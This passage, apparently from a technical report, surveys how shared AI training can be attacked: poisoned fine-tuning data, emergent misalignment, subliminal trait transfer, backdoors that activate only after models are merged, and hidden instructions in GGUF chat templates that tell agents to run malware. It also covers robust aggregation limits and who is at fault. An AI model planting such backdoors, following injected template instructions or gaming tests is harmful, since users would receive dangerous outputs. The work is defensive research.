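Fine-tuning showed a similar pattern. When Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. An attacker therefore needs about the same amount of poisoned data for a bigger model, and has more text to hide it in.

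In Covenant-72B's training text, 250 such documents would make up about one token in 2.6 million. The largest model in the experiments was less than a fifth the size of Covenant-72B, so whether 250 would be enough is a guess. The training text came from the public web, so its unknown authors also contributed to the model.

Gibberish is also easy to teach and easy to notice. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training. When they continued training another poisoned model on clean text, its backdoor gradually weakened.

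### Narrow data, broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it in other ways, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models. Training on incorrect medical advice can also cause it, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists even harmless or unrelated training data among the known causes.

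*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) discusses one possible explanation, which is that the model generalises from the bad examples to an "evil" persona. Such a persona would write insecure code and also give bad advice about everything else. If so, a contributor who supplied bad medical answers to the household assistant could have made it more likely to recommend the charcoal grill, although none of those answers mentioned heating.

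It isn't clear how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found it consistently in only two. The problem was concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion parameters. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the dataset. Earlier work had suggested that a little good data quickly corrects a misaligned model, but most of that recovery disappeared when Rao's team controlled for response length.

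Measured rates of misalignment are hard to compare because, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out, they depend on the dataset, the model and the training set-up. A model that has only become worse at answering can also look misaligned. Misbehaviour also varies from one test question to another, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), so a short test could miss it.

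Equal amounts of bad data can do very different amounts of damage. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reports that training on one selected 5 per cent of the bad examples produced misalignment rates of up to 60 per cent, while training on a different 5 per cent produced only 20 per cent. One contributor could therefore do three times as much harm as another who submitted the same number of bad answers, without either of them knowing.

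A coordinator can reduce this risk by changing how the model is trained. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models mastered the task before they became misaligned, and stopping early avoided the problem in most cases while keeping over 90 per cent of the task performance. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared several remedies and found that mixing carefully chosen safety examples into the fine-tuning worked best overall. Screening the contributions is less dependable. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

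### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Data that contain nothing bad can still carry a trait from one model to another, an effect called subliminal learning that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated part of that work in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, had it continue lists of random numbers, and discarded any output that wasn't a properly formatted list. They then fine-tuned a "student", another copy of the same base model, on 10,000 of the lists. They also trained a control student on lists from a teacher with no such instruction.

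When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. The effect was stronger for politicians. One Qwen student trained on lists of numbers from a teacher told to love Donald Trump named Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control student. Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell a trait-carrying teacher's lists from ordinary ones, and it did hardly better than chance. A more sophisticated detector might do better, but a person reading the lists could not tell them apart.

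Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and the student must start from the same parameters. One hypothesis is that each model has accidental links between tokens, so that raising the probability of a certain number also raises the probability of "owl". Copies of the same base model would share these links, but unrelated models would not. The requirement limits the danger much less in shared training than in ordinary data collection, because the contributors usually all work from the same base model, and some may use it to write their data.

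Many attempts at subliminal learning fail. Van der Weijden and colleagues saw almost no effect in Ministral, and some Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's animal. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on the rank (size) of the LoRA adapter and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. At the best rank, a Qwen student trained in this way to favour wolves named them 50.4 per cent of the time under the prompt used in training, but only 12.9 per cent of the time with no prompt, compared with 8.9 per cent for the untrained model.

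"Artifact" may be too strong, since a later experiment by Clarke and colleagues produced the effect with full fine-tuning, although it usually faded as training went on. Even if the effect occurred only with LoRA, it would still matter for projects whose contributors fine-tune with LoRA, as many do to save memory. The effect's dependence on the prompt also makes testing harder, because an auditor who uses a different system prompt from the one in training may miss the trait.

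The effect takes other forms:

- Text can carry a trait even when it faithfully paraphrases somebody else's. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found strong transmission for two of five traits, but tested only one model, GPT-4.1 nano.
- The student may pick up a neighbouring trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher that loved emerald could make its student favour green more than emerald, so a test for emerald alone would understate the effect.
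- A contributor who only gives scores can pass on a trait. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, had a judge model score a student's answers without writing anything that the student saw. The trait took hold in 17 of 48 experimental conditions.
- Once a trait has reached a student, it can persist. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) trained chains of models on one another's output and found that the trait faded only slowly.

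### When clean data makes poison work

Suppose Ana sends a poisoned dataset to a shared project and Ben sends a clean one. The coordinator trains a test model on each dataset, finds nothing wrong with either, and combines them. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that combining them can produce a backdoor that neither dataset produces alone.

In Clarke and colleagues' main experiment, a teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. A student trained on the combined set answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training longer on the Michael lists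 alone had no such effect, and training on 20 times as many of them without the clean lists produced German at most 4 per cent of the time.

Their proposed explanation is that in Ana's data the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always occur together. Training can link the German influence to either one, and is more likely to link it to the task, which is the larger feature. The student then shows no German influence in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. Ben's data contain the same task without the name or the influence, so the combined data rule out the task as the cause, which leaves the name.

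Clarke and colleagues express this as a simple regression model. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the student shows a fraction $L$ of the teacher's trait when the trigger is present:

$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

The number $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With their illustrative values, $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give $L=0.03$. Adding 100,000 clean lists of the same kind raises $L$ to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated examples leaves it at 0.03. The formula predicts almost no effect from poison alone, however much there is, but a Gemma student learned German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean ones.

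Beyond languages and lists of numbers, Clarke and colleagues also found the effect with examples of reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by gaming the test. They paired these examples with an "inoculation prompt", an instruction that openly asks for the bad behaviour. Developers use such prompts as a safety measure, hoping that the model will show the behaviour only when asked. A student trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7 per cent of the time under the inoculation prompt, not far above the untrained model's 4.3 per cent. When four-fifths of the training examples were ordinary good answers, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent, though it stayed at 4.5 per cent under a normal prompt.

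Clean data doesn't always offset bad data. Souly and colleagues found that it hardly mattered, but in earlier work that Clarke and colleagues cite, taking a quarter of the data from a neutral teacher almost eliminated subliminal learning. A coordinator therefore has to test the mixture rather than assume that a large amount of good data will dilute a small amount of bad data.

There are reasons for caution about Ana and Ben. Apart from a small image classifier, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned only two small language models, mostly with LoRA, on poison they had made themselves. They also trained with all the data in one place, so their experiments don't show whether the backdoor would still form under federated averaging.

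### Who is at fault

The family with carbon monoxide poisoning would have read the same advice about charcoal whether the cause was sabotage, a carelessly made dataset or an unlucky mixture of good datasets. To tell these causes apart, an investigator has to look at how the contributors acted.

Each deliberate attack has a culpable contributor, who wrote the false sums, altered a slice of the model, replaced a dataset or reversed the votes. That person meant to change the model and hid it, and may still be hard to find. Whoever altered a slice had to join the network, but whoever planted 250 documents on the web may never have had any contact with the project.

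If Ana poisoned her lists on purpose, only she is culpable, not Ben, even though the backdoor depended on both their datasets. An investigator who asked only whether the backdoor would have appeared without each dataset would have to blame them equally.

Other contributors are merely careless. Someone might submit insecure code without reviewing it, or medical answers without asking a doctor, and cause emergent misalignment. Someone else might submit text from a model without mentioning which model wrote it or what instructions it had. What counts as careless depends on what people could have known. Before 2025, hardly anyone would have suspected that a list of numbers generated by a model could pass on that model's traits. Contributors still can't be expected to spot a trait in the numbers, but they can easily say where the numbers came from.

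The coordinator may also be careless. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* suggests that some models behave badly because they are trained for too long, and in a shared run the coordinator usually decides when to stop. A coordinator who knows about the dilution result but still tests each dataset only in isolation is taking a risk.

Sometimes nobody is at fault for an unintended change in behaviour. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the names of American birds from an 1838 book, and the model began to behave like someone from the 19th century even on topics other than birds. The reward-hacking experiment suggests a more worrying case, in which one contributor attaches inoculation prompts to all of its bad examples as a safety precaution and another supplies good answers to similar questions. Combining the two datasets could produce a misaligned model, but a coordinator who had tested each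 one separately would have had little reason to expect this before Clarke and colleagues published their result in November 2026.

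## Merged models and adapters from public repositories

Clarke and colleagues created a backdoor by combining datasets that looked harmless separately, and something similar can happen with finished models. People download models from public repositories, combine their weights and upload the result. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of such merges on public hubs in the tens of thousands. These projects have no coordinator. The person who merges the models chooses the parent models and the formula, often without knowing much about how those models were trained.

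### How merging works

The simplest merge is an average. If $N$ parents have the parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$, the merged model has

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta_i$$

Task arithmetic gives the merger more control. It starts from the base model that all the parents share and works out how far each parent has moved from it. This difference, $\tau_i$, is the parent's task vector. The merger multiplies each task vector by a chosen weight $\lambda_i$ and adds the results to the base:

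$$\tau_i=\theta_i-\theta_{\text{base}},\qquad \theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\tau_i$$

When every weight is $1/N$, this is the plain average again. A weight can also be negative, which subtracts the task vector. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that subtracting the task vector of a model's safety training can recover an unsafe version of the model.

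Parents often disagree about whether a parameter should go up or down. The TIES method settles such conflicts in three steps:

1. Trim: keep only the largest changes in each task vector and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign: for each parameter, add up the upward changes and the downward changes. The larger total decides the direction.
3. Merge: average only the changes that go in the elected direction, and add the result to the base, usually after multiplying it by a weight.

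Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have each fine-tuned the same three-parameter model, Ana on medicine, Ben on code and Chloe on French. In this example, TIES keeps two changes per parent and uses a weight of 1.

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Ana's change | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Ben's change | −1.0 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Chloe's change | +0.2 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
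| Plain average | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Task arithmetic, all weights 0.5 | 1.85 | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| TIES | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

On parameter 1, Ana's and Chloe's changes add up to an increase of 0.7, while Ben's change is a decrease of 1.0. TIES keeps Ben's change and ignores the other two because it chooses the direction with the larger total change, even if fewer parents changed the parameter in that direction. Another popular method, DARE, drops a random share of each parent's changes and scales up the rest to compensate.

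When models are merged, one with large weight changes from fine-tuning can override another's safety training. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned one copy of a small Gemma model to grade how harmful medical requests are and another to refuse harmful requests. The refusing model's changes were four to five times larger in every layer, and they prevailed in 73.5 per cent of the cases where the two models had changed a weight in opposite directions. The merged models still refused 81 to 85 per cent of attacks, but their accuracy at grading harm fell from 77 per cent to at most 12.9 per cent, worse than guessing among the four grades. Size can't be the whole explanation, since three of the four merging methods did just as badly after the team cut the refusal training data to match.

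### Safety after an ordinary merge

In a 2024 paper subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues found that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the merged model unsafe. Their remedy was to include synthetic safety data when choosing the merging weights.

Later work suggests that the effect of a bad adapter also depends on the other adapters in the merge. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, merged adapters that showed emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow from training on narrow bad data. One adapter was trained on bad medical advice and another on risky financial advice. An equal mix of the two kept 95 per cent of the broad misbehaviour on a Qwen model and 92 per cent on a Llama model. An equal mix of a misaligned adapter and a harmless one kept about 1 per cent or none.

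However, mixing in the harmless adapter reduced the narrow harm less than the broad misbehaviour. When the harmless adapter made up 40 per cent of the mix, the Qwen medical adapter kept 10 per cent of its broad misbehaviour and 37 per cent of its bad medical answers. If one parent of the household assistant had learned dangerous heating advice, someone who tested the merged model with only general questions might find nothing wrong and release a model that still recommends the charcoal grill.

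Merges of well-behaved parents usually behave well on simple tests. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged every pair from a pool of five models and found that the ten merged models complied with almost none of a standard set of harmful requests. Ma's team made 120 merges from three base models, adding either a maths skill or an "uncensored" model, which somebody had altered to stop it refusing. The maths skill did not make Qwen or Llama answer more harmful requests, but the uncensored model raised Qwen's rate of harmful answers from 20 per cent to as much as 61 per cent and Llama's from 17 per cent to as much as 54 per cent. Mistral already answered 48 per cent of harmful requests, and both additions raised its rate, to between 51 and 65 per cent.

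Testing a merge with a fixed list of requests can also make it look safer than it is. When Ma and colleagues used a program that searches for wording that gets past a refusal, the rate of harmful answers from the Qwen maths merges rose from 10–24 per cent to 28–38 per cent. The Llama merges, which had looked about as safe as the Qwen ones, stayed at 12 per cent or less. The unmerged Qwen was just as easy to break, so the merges had probably inherited the weakness from it. This matters to an investigator because whoever merged the models may have missed the weakness without causing it.

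*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) found that merging a fine-tuned model with its base moved safety scores down towards the base model's level. It argues that such a merge adds no new risk because the base model is already public. This is a reasonable response to concerns about what criminals can download, but it doesn't help a user who expected the fine-tuned assistant and got something closer to the base model.

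Merging can also repair a model's safety. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduces the loss of safety. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) reports that merging made medical and financial versions of Llama 3 much safer, with little or no loss of their specialist skills. Both methods require whoever does the merge to already have a model with good safety behaviour.

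### Backdoors that survive the merge

Merging normally shrinks each parent model's changes, which may weaken a backdoor. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, found that existing backdoors in image classifiers worked less than 20 per cent of the time after merging. They then designed one that keeps working whether the backdoored parent gets a large or a small weight in the merge, with a success rate of over 90 per cent.

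This backdoor could also attack a task that someone else contributed. Suppose one company supplies a model that recognises everyday objects and another supplies one that reads road signs. The first company can make the merged model read a speed limit sign with the trigger on it as a stop sign. After an accident, people would naturally blame the company that supplied the road-sign model. But image classifiers are much simpler than language models, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on an assistant.

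*LoRATK* (2024) studied backdoors in the small language-model adapters that hobbyists share and combine. A later survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), repeated the attack by merging a backdoored adapter with ordinary ones from the community. The ordinary adapters' accuracy at their own tasks changed by only about one percentage point, so users who judged the merge by its task performance would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

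*Backdoor Vectors* (2025) treats a backdoor as another task vector and proposes a defence that subtracts a planted backdoor from the merge, even when the person merging the models knows nothing about the attack. It traces the underlying problem to the shared public base model, which every merge needs and the attacker also has.

### Parents that pass and a child that fails

Two experiments from 2026 went further and produced parent models that seemed safe until somebody merged them. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, the first of these, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered both parents before the merge. The table shows the percentage of 520 harmful requests that each model answered.

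| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original parents | 3.1 and 8.1 | 1.0 and 1.9 | 25.0 and 21.9 |
| Merge of the originals | 1.9 | 3.1 | 24.0 |
| Altered parents | 26.3 and 29.0 | 23.3 and 3.1 | 23.1 and 26.2 |
| Merge of the altered parents | 71.9 | 81.0 | 85.4 |

The merged models clearly fail, but the parents may not pass either. Three of the six altered parents answered more than 20 per cent of the requests, when their originals had answered fewer than 10 per cent. All six also lost between 5 and 16 points on a general knowledge test, which a careful person merging the models might have noticed. Where a merging method had an adjustable setting, Li and colleagues chose the value that did the most harm. The attack also works only if the person merging the models picks both of the attacker's models and gives them similar weight in the merge.

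Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the second, stronger experiment in *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*. They altered only one parent model, without knowing which models it would be merged with. On its own, the altered model complied with none of the 120 harmful test requests, with or without the trigger phrase. The unaltered Llama complied with 8 per cent, so someone looking for a safe parent model might well have preferred the altered one.

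After a merge with one or two clean models, the merged model answered about 86 to 96 per cent of the harmful requests when they contained the trigger. This happened with Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and with all three merging methods the team tried. Without the trigger, the Qwen merges still refused all the harmful requests, but the Llama merges answered 8 to 18 per cent of them. Whoever merged the Llama models could have noticed this by comparing the merged models with the ones they were made from.

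A detector called BEAT did no better than chance on the altered parent models but identified triggered requests to the merged models almost perfectly. However, BEAT examines requests as they arrive, so it can't detect a trigger until somebody uses it. It could protect a service that is already running, but someone merging models who didn't know the trigger phrase could not use it to prove in advance that the merged model was clean.

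Chen and colleagues tested models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, drew their training and test requests from the same collection, and counted harmful answers mainly by looking for keywords, which is a crude method. Even so, the gap between 0 and 86 per cent is too large for these problems to explain. The experiment is good evidence that somebody can build such a parent on purpose, but not that it happens by accident. The team's analysis suggests that ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce one.

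Another result makes accidents seem even less likely. Zhou and Rodolà compared merges of two adapters, each trained on a different task, with a single adapter trained on both tasks. The single adapter extracted a secret word from another model 23.7 per cent of the time, although nobody had trained it to do so. No merge exceeded 12.6 per cent. In this case, at least, merging the weights did not reproduce the ability that came from training on the combined data.

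Even a model derived from a single parent can fail a test that the parent passes. People often quantise a model, which means rounding its weights to compress it, so that it runs on a laptop. *Mind the Gap* describes models that appear benign at full precision but misbehave after conversion to GGUF, a popular file format for quantised models. In one test, quantisation raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points. Whoever quantised the model would have introduced the fault without knowing it.

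### The family tree

Models in public repositories form roughly a family tree. Base models are at the top, fine-tuned models and adapters descend from them, and compressed copies descend from those. A merged model has several parents, so it joins separate lines of descent. Chen and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone has more than 160 merged descendants.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg mapped these families for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the models' metadata and model cards, the pages on which uploaders describe them. Licences tended to drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive or share-alike ones, often in breach of the parent's licence. Later generations had shorter cards that relied more on templates and automatically generated text. Someone who picks a grandchild of a well-documented model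 to merge may therefore learn little about it, and may be relying on a licence that its uploader had no right to grant.

A tree built this way also depends on uploaders naming each model's parents, which the merging process does not require. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that merging models without understanding where their data came from can amplify undesirable behaviour, and it urges people to document their merges.

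When an uploader hasn't named a parent model, an investigator can test for one. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) proposes a method that needs only the models' answers. It gives two models the same prompts, counts how often they choose the same next token, and compares that count with the agreement between models known to be unrelated. If the difference is too large to be chance, it reports that one model descends from the other. In tests on more than 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of the pairs it reported were related, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the related pairs.

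Between 5% and 10% of the test's reports were wrong, even on a benchmark with many models that really were related. Among millions of mostly unrelated models, a larger share of its reports would be wrong. I would be wary of suing anyone based on this test alone.

If the weights are available, a test can be more exact. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), by Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, presents a test of whether two models started from separately chosen random parameters. The test compares the models' similarity with what chance would produce, and it correctly identified every related pair among 210 pairs of open models. Because all descendants of one base model share a starting point, the test could show that a merge is related to Ana's medical model, but not whether whoever made the merge used Ana's model or only the same base.

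### Five bad files in 3.3 million

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a security researcher's November 2026 scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two uploaders, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. The number of people affected may be lower, since one person can download a file several times.

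The attacks relied on the chat template, a small program stored with the model that formats each conversation into the model's input text. In one uploader's models, a trigger phrase made the template insert a false instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. The other uploader hid a Windows trojan after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that is never read by the software that runs models. Days later, this uploader changed the template so that the model would begin its answers with a command that started the trojan. Checking the model only on the day of upload would have missed this change.

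To a user, a poisoned template can look just like a backdoor in the weights, but it is much easier to repair. A template is readable text, and as Pillar Security's *from discovery to large scale validation* points out, anyone who reads it can spot the added instructions. Düzgün's tool can rebuild a clean file without changing the weights.

It would also leave Chen's doctored parent unchanged. A malware scanner looks for code that could run on the user's computer, or for places where such code might be hidden. A model can have a harmful disposition without any such code. Safe and dangerous versions of a model can have the same format, size and clean template, and differ only in the values of their weights. The result of five files in 3.3 million therefore doesn't show how many models on the site have bad dispositions.

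The host's scanners also look for malicious code. Protect AI, a security firm that works with Hugging Face, has examined more than four million models and flagged about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them, according to The Next Web (2026). But heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two models with malicious code that the scanners had not marked as unsafe.

### What each party could have tested

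An honest developer of a parent model knows its training data and can test the model by itself, but can't test every future merge. The 160 merged descendants of the Qwen model could form 12,720 different pairs, before anyone varied the merging weights or method. The developer can reasonably record the base model, the data and any known weaknesses for people who later merge the model. A malicious developer, like the attacker in Chen's experiment, knows exactly what is wrong with the model and has hidden it.

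Whoever merges the models chooses the combination and is the first person who can test the result. Sensible tests would include comparing it with each parent, asking questions about each parent's speciality, and trying attacks that adapt to the model's refusals. Ma and colleagues also propose a check before merging, which measures how far a task vector overlaps with the part of the weights responsible for refusal. This check can identify some models whose refusals somebody has removed, but it doesn't show whether the base model was already easy to break. None of these tests is likely to find a backdoor if the person merging the models doesn't know its trigger.

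The host sees every public upload and could run safety tests on public merges, but not on merges that people keep private. It can also see the labels that uploaders choose. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored or with similar terms. At least four of the five malicious files were also advertised as uncensored in their names.

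The host can act quickly once it knows of a problem, but only on its own site. By 29 November, two days after Düzgün's report, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). An identical copy of one file was still available from Ollama, another distributor, where it had 173 downloads.

If the household assistant were a merge, the blame for the charcoal advice would depend on which models had been merged. Someone who used a parent model labelled "uncensored" would have had reason to expect unsafe answers. But if the parent were like Chen's, they could have carefully tested both it and the merge and still released a dangerous model. In that case, the person most at fault would be the author who planted the backdoor.

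## Robust aggregation: the algorithms and their proven limits

Someone who merges finished models can choose which ones to use, but the coordinator of a permissionless run has to combine updates from strangers in every round before the next round can start. Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a formula that limits how far a few bad updates can move the model, even if the coordinator doesn't know which ones are bad.

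The standard version of the problem has $n$ contributors, of whom $f$ are Byzantine, so they may send anything. The coordinator may know an upper limit on $f$, but not who the attackers are. A model with parameters $\theta$ has the loss $\mathcal L_i(\theta)$ on the data of honest contributor $i$. The goal is to minimise the average loss of the honest contributors, the set $\mathcal H$:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathcal H}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\mathcal L_i(\theta)$$

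A contributor counts as "honest" just by following the procedure, even if they carelessly supply terrible data, and a successful rule will fit the model to that data too. A model with a low average loss may also still behave badly in rare situations.

### The rules

- The mean adds up the updates and divides by $n$. A single attacker can move it as far as it likes.
- The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. It sorts the proposed changes and uses the middle one.
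- The trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately. It drops the $k$ smallest and the $k$ largest changes and averages the rest. As *KeTS* (2025) points out, $k$ must be at least the number of attackers, so the method works only if they make up less than half of the contributors.
- Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares whole updates. It scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, then adopts the single update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates.
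- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.
- Norm clipping sets a maximum length $T$. If an update is longer than that, the coordinator multiplies it by $T$ divided by its length, and then averages as usual. Clipping limits the size of an attack but doesn't change its direction.
- Nearest-neighbour mixing is a preparatory step. It replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself, and another rule then combines the results. *ByzFL* (2025) explains that such steps reduce the differences between honest updates.

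Suppose six honest contributors propose changes of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 to one parameter, which average 1.0, and one attacker proposes −20.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −14 divided by 7 | −2.0 |
| Median | Fourth of the seven numbers in order | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean, $k=1$ | Drop −20 and 1.2, average the other five | 0.96 |
| Krum, $f=1$ | Choose the update with the lowest score | 1.0 |
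| Geometric median | Same as the median when there is one parameter | 1.0 |
| Norm clipping, $T=1.5$ | −20 becomes −1.5, then average all seven | 0.64 |
| Mixing, then trimmed mean | Honest updates all become 1.0, the attacker's becomes −2.53 | 1.0 |

Krum scores each update against its $n-f-2 = 4$ nearest neighbours. An update of 1.0 lies 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 away from its neighbours, so its score, the sum of the squared distances, is 0 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.06. The attacker's score is about 1,751.

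The attacker could have sent 0.7, which looks ordinary, instead of the conspicuous −20, and the trimmed mean would still have been 0.96, because the rule drops the lowest number whatever it is. A shift of 0.04 is small, but an attacker can push the same way in every round. One defence is momentum, where each contributor sends a running average of its recent gradients instead of the latest one. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) explains that this reduces the random noise in honest updates, which makes an attack harder to hide.

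*SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that because real updates contain millions or billions of numbers, an attack can be small in every coordinate and still be large overall. A shift of 0.001 in each of a million parameters, for example, has a total length of 1. Rules that process each parameter separately can miss such an attack. The geometric median considers whole updates, but when honest updates form several clusters, it may produce a compromise that suits none of them. Krum's guarantees assume that honest updates lie close together. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) proves that there is no limit to how much worse Krum's choice can be than the true geometric median.

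### How many attackers are too many

If half of the contributors are attackers, no aggregation rule can give a guarantee, because the attackers can pose as the honest half. The share of attackers at which guarantees become impossible is called the breakdown point, and for years one half was the only general figure for it. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) proved in *Robust Distributed Learning* that the breakdown point is lower when honest contributors have different data.

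They describe those differences with two numbers, $G$ and $B$. Honest contributors satisfy "$(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity" if, for every possible setting of the parameters,

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\left\|\nabla\mathcal L_i(\theta)-\nabla\mathcal L_{\mathcal H}(\theta)\right\|^2\;\le\;G^2+B^2\left\|\nabla\mathcal L_{\mathcal H}(\theta)\right\|^2$$

The left side is the average squared distance between an honest contributor's gradient and the honest average. At the best model for the honest group, the average gradient is zero, so $G^2$ limits how much the honest contributors' gradients can differ there. The $B^2$ term allows them to differ more when the average gradient is large. Earlier theory left out this term, so it did not cover even ordinary linear regression, where the differences can grow without limit.

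Under this condition, an algorithm can guarantee a final honest loss within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible one only if

$$\frac{f}{n}<\frac{1}{2+B^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon\ge\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f\,G^2}{n-(2+B^2)f}$$

Here $\mu$ is the minimum curvature of the honest loss. The table applies the result to 70 contributors, 7 of them attackers, with $\mu$ and $G$ set to 1.

| $B^2$ | Breakdown point | Lower limit on the guaranteed error |
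|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 1/9 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 1/10 | No guarantee |

Every row has the same number of attackers. As the honest contributors become less alike, the unavoidable error grows eightfold, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

The proof compares two situations that look identical to the coordinator. In a small version, there are three contributors, one of whom is an attacker. Ana's data give the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$, so she would set the parameter to 3. Ben's and Chloe's data both give $\tfrac12\theta^2$, so they would set it to 0.

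If Chloe is the attacker, the best value for the honest contributors, Ana and Ben, is 1.5. If Ana is the attacker, the best value for Ben and Chloe is 0. An attacker can follow the procedure with invented data, so the coordinator receives the same messages in both situations and has to give the same answer. The safest answer is 0.75, which leaves an error of 0.28 in both situations, because any other answer gives a larger error in one of them. The theorem's formula also gives 0.28, with $n=3$, $f=1$, $\mu=1$, $G^2=2.25$ and $B=0$.

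The full proof uses a group of $f$ contributors like Ana, a group of $f$ like Chloe and a middle group like Ben, and it makes the middle group's loss flatter. Ben then has little influence on the best value for Ana and Ben, which moves towards Ana's, and the correct answers in the two situations grow further apart. $B$ limits how flat Ben's loss can be compared with the others'. At or above the breakdown point, that limit no longer binds, so Allouah's team could make the middle group's loss as flat as they liked and move Ana's preferred value as far away as they liked, which could make the error arbitrarily large.

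A better formula can't solve this, because the updates don't contain the missing information. *Vision Paper* (2026) describes a realistic case in which a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions and an attacker spreading misinformation send indistinguishable updates. A coordinator needs outside information to tell them apart. Under a rule called FLTrust, for example, the server trains on its own small, clean dataset and gives more weight to contributors' updates that point in a similar direction to the resulting update. Whoever chooses that dataset therefore strongly influences which contributors count as normal.

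### From a bowl to a language model

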